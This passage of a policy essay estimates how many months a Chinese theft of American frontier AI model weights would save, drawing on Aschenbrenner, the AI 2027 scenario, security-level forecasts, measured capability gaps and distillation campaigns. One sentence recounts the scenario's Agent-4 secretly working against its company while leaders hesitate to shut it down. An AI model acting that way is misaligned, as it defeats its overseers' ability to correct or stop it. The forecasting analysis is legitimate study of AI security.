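Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues that Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI is imminent rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny. This matters for theft because the whole lead would vanish only if the stolen model could automate research. If such a model does not arrive until 2035, a theft in 2027 would save only as much time as the theft of an ordinary model. Kannegieter's objection does not address what would happen once such a model exists.

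A more fundamental criticism appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. *Against Aschenbrenner* rejects Aschenbrenner's claim to describe a race that is coming anyway. It argues that he makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national survival. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why states in the twentieth century did too little about threats to all of humanity. He argues that the language of defending the nation won out over the language of protecting humankind.

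Aschenbrenner anticipated some of this. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and that a government takeover of AGI development will come whether people like it or not. He also calls the hope of an international treaty on safety fanciful. He argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that if a lead of months could be decisive, each side would be tempted to break the agreement and race ahead.

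This doesn't fully answer the criticism, and one of his own observations counts against him. In *Lock Down the Labs* he calls it a "saving grace" that China's leaders probably do not yet take AGI seriously enough to order their most extreme espionage. An influential essay that says a single stolen file could deliver superintelligence gives them a reason to do so. Harris and Harris, who favour preparing for a national project, accept that such a project would invite China to accelerate its own programme and try to slow down the American one. It is hard to know how much any essay affects Chinese policy, and Chinese leaders can read the same technical papers as everyone else. But if such warnings lead China to try harder, its spies may steal the next model sooner after it is finished, and each theft would save more time.

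## April 2025: the AI 2027 scenario, from six months behind to two

Ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) put dates and numbers on the kind of theft he feared. It describes the arrival of superintelligence month by month. In it, China trails by six months in mid-2026, steals an American model in February 2027 and trails by two months in August. These are the most explicit numbers published for a single theft.

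Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; Scott Alexander, a blogger; and Romeo Dean, who wrote a separate forecast of the companies' security. They drew on existing trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present the scenario as their best guess at one of many possible futures, and they warn that the part after 2026, which includes the theft, is much less well grounded.

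The companies are fictional. OpenBrain is the leading American developer and DeepCent the leading Chinese one.

| Date | Event in the scenario | OpenBrain's research multiplier | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 for research | 1.5 | – |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI companies' research | – | 6 months |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain is still training Agent-2 | 3 | – |
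| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | – | – |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4 | – |
| June 2027 | AI does most of OpenBrain's research | 10 | – |
| August 2027 | DeepCent has the stolen Agent-2 running and has trained it further | 25 | 2 months |
| November 2027, in one of two endings | OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work | 250 | 3 months |

### Where the starting figures come from

The six-month lag is a judgement. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with OpenAI's o1, a model of similar ability released the month before. They think the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and had something comparable to R1 a few months before the release. L is also measured from completion rather than release. They don't explain in the footnote why the gap should be six months in 2026, although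 six is close to what scaling01 measured on Epoch's index that July.

Much of China's lag in the scenario comes from a shortage of chips. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its domestically made chips are about three years behind.

The other early figure is about research speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that China could increase its research speed by "nearly 50%" if it stole Agent-1. The footnote to that sentence explains why safety researchers regard automated AI research as a dangerous capability, not how the number was derived, as the Alignment Forum version of *AI 2027* confirms. The number most likely comes from OpenBrain's own speedup, since the same passage has OpenBrain's algorithms improving 50% faster with Agent-1's help. If so, the authors assume that a thief gets almost the full benefit.

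That is probably too generous. OpenBrain has already released Agent-1 to the public, so a Chinese lab that can get an account doesn't need the weights for ordinary coding help. The weights would still free it from OpenBrain's monitoring and usage limits and let it retrain the model for its own purposes.

DeepCent's smaller supply of chips is another reason for doubt. The multiplier measures how much faster a developer makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. With fewer chips, DeepCent would wait longer, so the same model should give it a lower multiplier than it gives OpenBrain.

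### What the research help is worth

A multiplier of 1.5 does not make AI progress as a whole 50% faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, and a stolen research assistant speeds up only the algorithms. The gain is therefore

months gained = (m − 1) × T × a

where m is the multiplier, T is the number of months the rival uses the model, and a is the share of progress that comes from algorithms. The formula is arithmetic on the authors' definitions and does not appear in their work.

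With m = 1.5, T = 6 and a = ½, the gain is 0.5 × 6 × 0.5 = 1.5 months. In an ordinary month the rival makes half a month's progress from algorithms and half from computing power. Agent-1 raises the algorithmic part to 0.75 months, for a total of 1.25, so in six months the rival makes 7.5 months of progress. The rough estimate in the previous section had no factor a because it counted only algorithmic progress.

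AI 2027 uses a simpler rule and halves the multiplier, so OpenBrain's tenfold multiplier in June 2027 makes overall progress about five times as fast, where the formula gives 5.5. Alexander repeats the halving in a companion essay, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The difference hardly matters at ten, but at 1.5 the simpler rule would give 0.75, implying that AI help slows research down.

OpenBrain also uses Agent-1, so a rival that steals it only matches OpenBrain's pace. The theft keeps the gap from growing by 1.5 months' worth of progress but doesn't close any of the existing gap.

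Like the estimate in the previous section, the formula assumes that the rival has no AI help of its own. If it does, the 1 in the formula should be replaced by the multiplier from its own models. A country six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 would have models roughly like the early Agent-1, with a multiplier near 1.5. OpenBrain's latest version of Agent-1 reaches 2 by January 2027, so 1.75 is a reasonable guess for OpenBrain's multiplier in mid-2026. The theft would then save the rival (1.75 − 1.5) × 6 × 0.5 = 0.75 months.

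Alexander's essay also reports an objection much like Bradbury's, that a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the search for better algorithms. The scenario partly includes this limit. In September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but its algorithms improve only about 50 times faster because it lacks the chips for more experiments. DeepCent has about half OpenBrain's computing power, so it would hit the limit sooner.

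### Steal now or wait

In mid-2026 the Chinese leaders in the story think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it.

The research formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of waiting to steal Agent-2 instead of Agent-1. Stealing Agent-1 in July 2026 and using it until August 2027 would gain 0.5 × 13 × 0.5 = 3.25 months. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, so using it from February to August 2027 would gain 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 6 months. Waiting is better if the later attempt is more than 54% (3.25 ÷ 6) as likely to succeed as the earlier one. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no such threshold.

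China's own progress strengthens the case for waiting. With a six-month lag, it would have built something like the July 2026 version of Agent-1 by January 2027, and a stolen copy of that model would then give it little advantage. OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 to itself, so nobody can pay for access to it.

Waiting is also risky in the scenario, because OpenBrain goes from RAND's second security level to its third between early and mid-2026 and is trying to go further. China waits and still steals Agent-2, but Russia tries and fails, partly because it waited too long.

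In the basic sum, the thief wants to steal a model as soon as possible after it is finished. A spy service with only one chance also has to consider which model to take, and it may be sensible to pass up a good one if several more capable models are coming.

### Did the theft save four months?

Subtracting the later lag from the earlier one gives 6 − 2 = 4 months saved. AI 2027 does not give this figure. Its authors' own summary says only that the theft reduces the American lead time and so makes competitive pressure worse.

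The basic sum from the first section gives the same answer. Agent-2 exists in January and China steals it in February, so x is about one month. According to a footnote, DeepCent uses Agent-2 to fix its own technical problems and within "a month or so" runs its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans. If y is also one month, the theft saves 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 months and leaves a gap of two months.

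However, Agent-2 has no completion date, because OpenBrain updates it every day and never really stops training it. China steals a snapshot of a model that goes on improving, so January is a somewhat arbitrary starting point for x.

The subtraction also compares two dates more than a year apart. The time saved by the theft is the lag China would have had in August 2027 without it, minus two months. AI 2027 doesn't give that lag. Dean's forecast helps a little, because he keeps China about six months behind until the theft, but he doesn't say what would have happened afterwards without it.

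The other American companies steal nothing, so they are a rough guide to how DeepCent would have done without the theft. At the end of 2025 they trail OpenBrain by three to nine months. In July 2027 they release models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, so they are still about six months behind, or somewhat less if they had those models in-house before the release. If DeepCent would have kept up as well as they did, four months is about right for the time the theft saved. The theft also puts DeepCent ahead of every American company except OpenBrain.

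Without the theft, DeepCent might have fallen further behind, because it has weaker models and poorer chips. Suppose that from February it had taken twice as long as OpenBrain to make the same progress. In February it would have been at OpenBrain's level of the previous August, six months behind. Six months later it would have reached OpenBrain's level of November 2026, nine months behind, so the theft would have saved seven months instead of four.

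However, part of the four-month reduction in China's lag comes from stolen algorithmic secrets and pooled chips. Spies pass OpenBrain's secrets to China throughout the scenario, and the last of them reports the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before losing access. China also pools its chips, so that the group around DeepCent has nearly half of the country's AI computing power in mid-2026 and almost all of it by August 2027. The secrets and the pooling would both have reduced the lag even if nobody had stolen any weights. The secrets are useful only because China has a large AI project of its own. Russian spies also steal secrets from American companies, but Russia gains little from them.

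Four months is a fair reading of the scenario, but it is only as reliable as the two numbers it comes from. The two-month figure, at least, is consistent with the rest of the scenario, in which DeepCent's AIs give it a multiplier of 10 in August, the same as OpenBrain had in June.

The two-month gap later widens. DeepCent moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, and is three months behind by November in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing. Subtracting those three months from the original six would give a saving of three months.

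### Why a month is not a fixed unit

A two-month lag equals 20 months of ordinary algorithmic progress at a multiplier of 10, and 50 months at a multiplier of 25. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August. If it grows at a steady percentage rate in between, the lag equals about 33 months of ordinary progress.

In mid-2026, OpenBrain's multiplier was about 1.5, so China's six-month lag equaled about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. That gap in progress has since more than tripled, even though the lag in calendar time has fallen by two thirds, to two months.

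China would still have been much worse off without the theft. The table compares the two cases in August 2027, assuming China's lag would have stayed at six months without the theft. The right-hand column uses steady percentage growth to fill in the months between the scenario's published multipliers.

| China's position in August 2027 | Calendar months behind | Months of ordinary algorithmic progress behind |
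|---|---|---|
| Without the theft | 6 | 56 |
| With the theft | 2 | 33 |
| Saved by the theft | 4 | 23 |

A writer could therefore correctly describe the same theft as saving four months or as saving nearly two years of algorithmic progress. This is one way to make sense of phrases such as "years of AI progress", but only once AI is greatly speeding up research, because the two numbers are nearly the same for an ordinary model.

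The figures are smaller if they include computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. If progress comes half from algorithms and half from computing power, as the authors assume, two months at multipliers of 10 to 25 amount to 11 to 26 months of overall progress.

An early version of *AI 2027* contains a worked example of the same effect. It considers the step from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to one that can do all of its research. The authors estimate that people working alone would need about 3.5 years, or 42 months, for this step. With AI help the multiplier rises from 5 at the start to 25 at the end, growing exponentially as the work advances. The time needed is then

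42 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 4.2 months

which agrees with the four months they report. The pace is uneven, and by the same calculation the last two months alone contain about 28 of the 42 months of work. A rival that is two months behind at the end of this step therefore still has two thirds of it to do.

AI 2027 notes that this comparison has a limit, because a multiplier measures research speed relative to ordinary research, which would eventually run into diminishing returns. In its example, if people would have reached the limits of a field after five to ten years, a hundredfold multiplier reaches them within 18 to 37 days. The value of a month would therefore rise steeply, then fall when OpenBrain reached those limits and stalled. Until it found a new approach, a rival two months behind could catch up without further theft.

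In the scenario, the two-month gap matters mostly because it makes OpenBrain afraid to stop. In September 2027 its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to shut it down for further tests, but the leadership hesitates because DeepCent is so close behind. This is Aschenbrenner's argument about room for a pause, and it depends on the remaining gap rather than on how many months the theft saved.

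### What the security forecast adds

Dean (2025) argues in *Security Forecast* that the theft is possible. He splits RAND's five security levels into separate scales for weights and algorithmic secrets. A company meets a level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's class of attacker from stealing a frontier model in under two months.

Dean's standard has a two-month limit, so a company could meet it and still lose a model to an operation that takes three months. If the rival were six months behind and needed one month to get the copy working, the months-saved formula gives a saving of two months. If the rival were only three months behind, the theft would save it nothing, so the same protection is worth more when the rival is close behind.

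Dean's standard for secrets is far stricter. He takes the ten kilobytes of information from the past month that would be most useful to a rival, and a company fails if a tenth of it, well under a page of text, leaks. He assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with access are initially working for the other side, roughly the rate among leading staff of the Manhattan Project, and that the share peaks at 1% in 2026. He expects about 2,000 people to have access that year, which would mean about 20 leakers. This is why, in the scenario, China gets secrets almost continuously but gets the weights only once.

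Dean expects American companies to protect their weights better during 2026 because their lead over China, "still around 6 months in calendar time", matters more once AI speeds up research. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 anyway and the American government then steps in. Dean estimates that going from the third security level to the fifth takes about 12 months, even with top-priority government support.

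Some of these forecasts draw on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Dean reports a strong consensus among them that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, which he takes as a sign that present security is far too weak. Most respondents also thought that companies would need government help to reach the fifth security level, and that reaching it would take more than six months. Their answers to another question suggested that even a closely watched group of 200 employees might contain a spy.

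The polls support the claim that China could steal a model, but not the six-month or two-month figures, because none of the questions covered how much time a theft would save. Dean's view on whether a theft is possible is not unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

### One theft or two

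After the scenario came out, a reader asked online whether it was naive to assume that China would steal weights only once or twice. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible, and that the team had considered the choice a toss-up. They chose a single theft for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower. And since China was only two to three months behind for the rest of 2027, a second theft would not bring enough benefit to justify the added difficulty.

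The first reason is stronger. In the scenario, a similar operation against Agent-3 would take more than three months because of OpenBrain's new defences. With x above three months and L at two or three, the months-saved formula gives zero.

The second reason is weaker because algorithmic progress is much faster than usual by late 2027. Suppose China could steal the next model after one month and have it running two weeks later. With a two-month lag, this would save only half a month. But at a multiplier of 25, half a month brings more than 12 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, which a government in such a race would surely want. Whether a second theft is worth the trouble therefore depends on how fast it can be done, not only on the size of the gap.

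Another participant in the discussion, who had commented on the scenario before its release but did not write it, thought China probably would have stolen the full weights again. He had become less confident in the defences because developers were moving towards smaller models trained more by reinforcement learning, and because better compression looked possible. Both would make the file smaller and quicker to steal. He thought a single theft was plausible but less likely. He also noted that the scenario has only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes really good in December 2027, so two thefts would give China two of the three.

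He also raised the possibility that China could, without the weights, use distillation to copy what a model had learned from reinforcement learning and train that into its own model. Like other distillation, this would shorten L, so a theft would save less time.

### Later revisions

The authors have since added notes to *AI 2027* that make its dates less firm. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast for an automated coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding, to a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A December note gives Lifland's median for the automated coder at publication as 2030. The text still gives the lags as six months and two months.

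As with Aschenbrenner's forecast, an early theft is less valuable if the milestones come later. If the automated coder does not arrive until 2030, a model stolen in February 2027 may be closer to Agent-1 than Agent-2, and six months of research help from it would save at most the 1.5 months calculated above.

A delay also gives the defenders more time. Dean's estimate of 12 months to go from the third security level to the fifth would fit within the extra year and a half, so OpenBrain could in principle have its strongest defences ready before it built a model worth a state's best effort to steal. In the scenario, though, the government decides to help largely because Agent-2 is stolen, and Dean does not expect a private company to reach the fifth level without that help.

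## 2025 and 2026: the measured lead as a limit on what theft can save

AI 2027's six-month starting lag was a judgement. By late 2026 several groups had measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. Theft cannot save more time than the lead, so their results give an upper limit on the time China could gain by stealing a released model.

This limit applies only to the use of the stolen model, not to any help it gives with later models. The limit is higher for a model a company keeps in-house, because the thief does not have to wait for its release.

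### The latest figures

Epoch AI's mean gap of seven months between 2023 and 2025 comes from its capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. As scaling01 explains, Epoch rates each test for difficulty and for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and rates each model for ability. It chooses the values that best reproduce all the scores. This lets it compare models that took different tests, but a single model's score is not very precise. Epoch gives DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, 144.6 points, with a range of 141.0 to 147.2. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, so that range covers more than five months of progress. The three-year average is steadier, and a newer comparison agrees with it. Ahmed reports that Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

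80,000 Hours gives almost the same figure in an episode from late 2026, saying that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Both figures are backward-looking, whereas scaling01 forecasts 11 months until China matches Mythos Preview, based on the national trend. The same method gives 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 months for Z.ai, the two Chinese companies that are improving fastest.

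David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In 2025 he had told Fox Business, in *China closes gap in AI model development*, that the lead was "maybe three to six months". Neither figure comes with a method, and he used the later one to make a political argument that "every month counts" in the race with China.

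Sacks's estimate rose while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured a shrinking gap. In July 2026, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, as NDTV reports in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

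AISI's figures cover only cyber tasks. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* that AISI gave the models single problems, such as finding security flaws and analysing encryption, and longer exercises in which they had to carry out an attack unaided. The figures are directly relevant to a state that wants a stolen model for hacking, but they are a poor guide to the lag in science or general reasoning.

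### Why the real lead may be longer

The best evidence that public tests understate the lead comes from Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. He found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to *China is having another AI moment* in Hindustan Times. He thinks Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

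American companies do this too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an essay on how Chinese labs keep up, calls subtle tuning towards benchmarks the industry standard and says many companies buy training data for whichever tests they are behind on. If everyone did it equally, the gap would look the same on public and private tests. Tveit Ihle's finding suggests that Chinese companies do it more or gain more from it. According to Interconnects, their motive is that high scores directly affect Chinese companies' share prices and help them raise money.

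GLM-5.2, which Z.ai announced in June 2026, shows how far a developer's account can differ from an outside test. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then about two weeks old. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Part of the difference is that Z.ai's comparison covered only coding, where Chinese models are strongest.

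scaling01 adds reasons that apply even to good tests. Scores ignore how large a model is and how much computing it needs to reach an answer, and Chinese models tend to need more. American companies also test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add another month to the true gap.

The measured lead could also be too long. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models it has not made public. If so, L is shorter than any test can show, and a theft would save less time.

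For each of these gaps, the table shows the most time a theft could save, assuming the theft happens one month after release and the copy takes another month to get running.

| Measure | Gap in months | Months saved after a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, mean for 2023 to 2025 | 7 | 5 |
| Dozens of tests, late 2026 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Sacks's statement, June 2026 | 6 to 9 | 4 to 7 |
| AISI's cyber tasks, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 | 2 to 5 |
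| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | 6 | 4 |
| Tveit Ihle, public tests | 4 to 6 | 2 to 4 |
| Tveit Ihle, private tests | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 |

The choice between public and private tests changes the estimated saving from theft proportionally more than it changes the gap itself. At the midpoint of each range, the gap goes from five months to nine, which is less than double, while the saving goes from three months to seven, which is more than double. The saving changes more because the two-month delay takes up a larger share of a shorter lead.

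Analysts also disagree about whether the gap will shrink or grow. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared open-weight and closed models by the length of task they can complete and found a gap of 4.4 months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla estimates that the length of task doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates lasted, open models would catch up in about a year, and stealing a released model would then save no time. However, Mozilla promotes open models, and scaling01's trend lines on Epoch's index never cross. Ahmed expects the gap to widen, to as much as nine months, as the United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad and American companies block distillation.

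### DeepSeek and the theft that Greenblatt already expected

Much of the public debate about the gap began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and many people concluded that the United States could no longer count on a long lead. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, also titled *Minding the Gap*, charts the American lead on Epoch's index, which fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when R1 came out. It is the web companion to an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank.

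Soon afterwards, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that this should hardly change forecasts of the gap at the time that matters most, when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. He had already expected that, if such AI arrived soon, American security would be too weak to stop China from stealing the leading models and the methods behind them. He therefore expected the two sides to be roughly equal apart from their chips and how well they used their AI, whatever China's own companies achieved. He thinks the United States would steal from DeepSeek too, if DeepSeek were ahead and kept its models closed.

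Greenblatt uses RAND's security levels to assess whether a theft would succeed at three stages of AI. He expects companies to be at SL3 or below when AI makes research labour ten times faster, so a state that wanted such a model could easily steal it. By the time AI outperforms the best human experts, security might have reached SL4, but he thinks a theft would still probably succeed. He expects defences to prevent theft only when AI is far beyond human ability, partly because AI would have helped to build those defences.

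Greenblatt gives no figure in months. In the basic sum, the gap after a theft is x + y, the time that theft and setup take, and does not depend on the lead, L. Suppose R1 showed that China was 6 months behind instead of 12, and that theft and setup take two months in total. If theft is certain, the United States ends up two months ahead in both cases, so the forecast gap does not change. But the theft now saves China 4 months instead of 10. Greenblatt's argument therefore supports a small change in the expected gap and a large cut in the time the theft saves.

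If theft is only likely, the expected gap is

p × (x + y) + (1 − p) × L

where p is the chance that China steals the model. The formula and the figures below are illustrations, not Greenblatt's.

| Chance of theft | Expected gap if L is 12 months | Expected gap if L is 6 months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

His conclusion holds if theft is very likely. Someone who puts the chance at 20% should change their forecast by nearly five months. The conclusion is about future models, and he does not claim that China had stolen the models of 2025. Because no theft of those models was confirmed, R1 was a good reason to shorten estimates of the lead at that time.

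Greenblatt does accept that DeepSeek's success matters in one way, because a stronger Chinese industry would probably adapt a stolen model faster, which shortens the setup time y. If setup took two weeks instead of a month, the gap after the theft would fall from 2 months to 1.5.

He thinks chips would then be the most important remaining difference between the two countries, because AI can help with setup and with using the model well. He therefore argues that export controls need to cover chips for running models as well as for training them.

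### Distillation as another route

Distillation lets a Chinese developer acquire some of an American model's abilities through its answers alone. *Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, describes four methods. The developer can train its own model on the American model's answers or on its written-out reasoning. It can also have the American model clean the training data or grade the Chinese model's answers during reinforcement learning.

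Distillation can begin as soon as a model is public. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new Claude, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Training a model on the outputs takes much longer, but it still helps China match the American model sooner, so a theft would save less time.

CNAS cites the volume of data as evidence that the effect is large. Anthropic attributes 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, and Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even a third of this, 50 to 133 billion tokens, would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. CNAS describes this difference as "orders of magnitude", but it is about one order of magnitude.

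SCSP lists 13 million exchanges for MiniMax and only 150,000 for DeepSeek. If the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek collected between 1 and 4 billion tokens, less than it used for R1. Anthropic counted only the activity it detected on its own models, so the true totals could be much higher. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a further campaign in which five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

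### How many months distillation is worth

Neither message counts nor test scores show how much time distillation saves. CNAS explains that measuring this directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the data and the starting model. Chinese models score higher on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the skills easiest to copy, or that they concentrated on commercially valuable skills.

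SCSP measures the gap in points, not months, and warns that "convergence does not establish causation". Its chart gives another reason for caution about crediting distillation, because the sharp narrowing before January 2025 came before the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. By November 2025 the gap had widened again to about 9 points, or nearly eight months at 14 points a year. Earlier distillation may have gone undetected, though, and Sacks said in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

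Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, call the size of distillation's effect "unclear and disputed" and give no figure. They note that another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training and do not always improve the result. They still want sanctions on the companies involved. They also worry that distillation makes China look more capable of independent progress than it is, and compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead.

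ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains how the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, reached a figure in months. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

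The 13-month estimate is plausible, because a sixteenfold advantage amounts to about 12.3 months at the fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute that follows from RAND's figures. The estimate also implies that each doubling of computing power amounts to 3.25 months. Two doublings, a fourfold increase, therefore amount to 6.5 months, which agrees with 80,000 Hours' remark that distillation is like having four times as many chips.

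The 6.5-month estimate is less certain. The institute calibrated it against evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1. In one, described by Hindustan Times, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But the small model was far weaker than the one it learned from. A Chinese model already close to the frontier has less to learn from an American one, and the experiment doesn't show how much less.

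ChinaTalk's author thinks China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from following American work, because distillation is only one of the gains. Chinese labs can also read about new techniques, and they can buy the same training data much more cheaply by waiting a few months. The author counts model theft as a gain too. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar estimate for distillation alone. He told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

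*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that the outputs of frontier models are a very efficient way to give a new model its first reasoning skills, but argues that they are not the main source of Chinese progress and that cutting off access would not slow it substantially. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, instead says China is close behind because of distillation and loopholes in export controls.

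ByteDance's experience is modest evidence that distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use it and acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind, though he did not say by how much.

If the Institute for Progress is right, distillation greatly reduces the value of stealing a released model. With a lead (L) of 6.5 months and the usual two-month delay, the theft saves 4.5 months. Without distillation, L would be 13 months and the same theft would save 11. If the sceptics are right, L would be close to 6.5 months even without distillation, and the theft would still save about 4.5.

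### What the weights add

A thief with the weights has the whole model, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about, while a distiller has only a collection of the model's answers and must still train another model on them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the result depends partly on how many answers the distiller collected and how much computing power it has for training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation and concluded that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times.

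A White House memorandum of April 2026 made the same point, that distilled models appear to match the original only on certain tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the cyber skills of the Chinese model GLM-5.1. Both can be right, since a distilled model may match the original in one field and trail it in others. Theft would then save little time in the first field and much more in the rest.

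Someone who runs a copy of the weights on their own chips can also read the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI no longer show to customers.

A thief has to supply the chips to run a stolen model, a burden that distillation partly avoids. The American company uses its own chips to answer a distiller's questions, and CNAS notes that this leaves Chinese developers' chips free for other uses. The public weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for serving the model uses at least 64 specialised chips. A large Chinese company could supply that many chips for research.

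A state could combine the two methods by stealing a model and then distilling from the stolen copy. This would become more attractive if American companies shut distillers out. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, which is enough to train another model to program. The gap would widen only gradually, because Chinese models would keep what they had already learned. But if the gap reached the nine months that Ahmed considers possible, a theft with a two-month delay would save seven months, compared with 4.5 months at the gap that 80,000 Hours reports.

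## 2026: claims about theft of unreleased models

Chinese developers can distil a model only if they have access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software. According to its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic restricted access so that these organisations could repair their systems first.

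A rival cannot buy an unreleased model or train on its answers, so stealing one is worth more than stealing a released model. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief on securing unreleased models made this argument before Mythos Preview, in about spring 2025, calling "internal models" the real risk and public ones a distraction. The dates in the Mythos Preview case make it possible to work out how much more time a theft before release would save a rival.

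### Counting from completion

Most published leads run from release to release, so they need converting. The lead from completion is

L = G + h(US) − h(China)

where G is the gap between releases and each h is the time that country's developer keeps a finished model to itself. This follows from the definitions and is not a published formula.

If the American company uses its model internally for three months before release and the Chinese company releases at once, the 6.5-month public gap from the previous section gives an L of 9.5 months. A thief who copies the model one month after completion and needs another month to get it running saves 7.5 months. If he copies it one month after release instead, x is four months and the saving drops to 4.5 months.

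The three months are an assumption, but the rollout of Mythos Preview provides two actual intervals. Anthropic's staff got a first version on 24 February, and the partners got the model 42 days later, on 7 April. The public waited longer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. If he meant until the release of its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public waited between 97 and 108 days from 24 February. The upper limit is 12 June, when the government suspended both models, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

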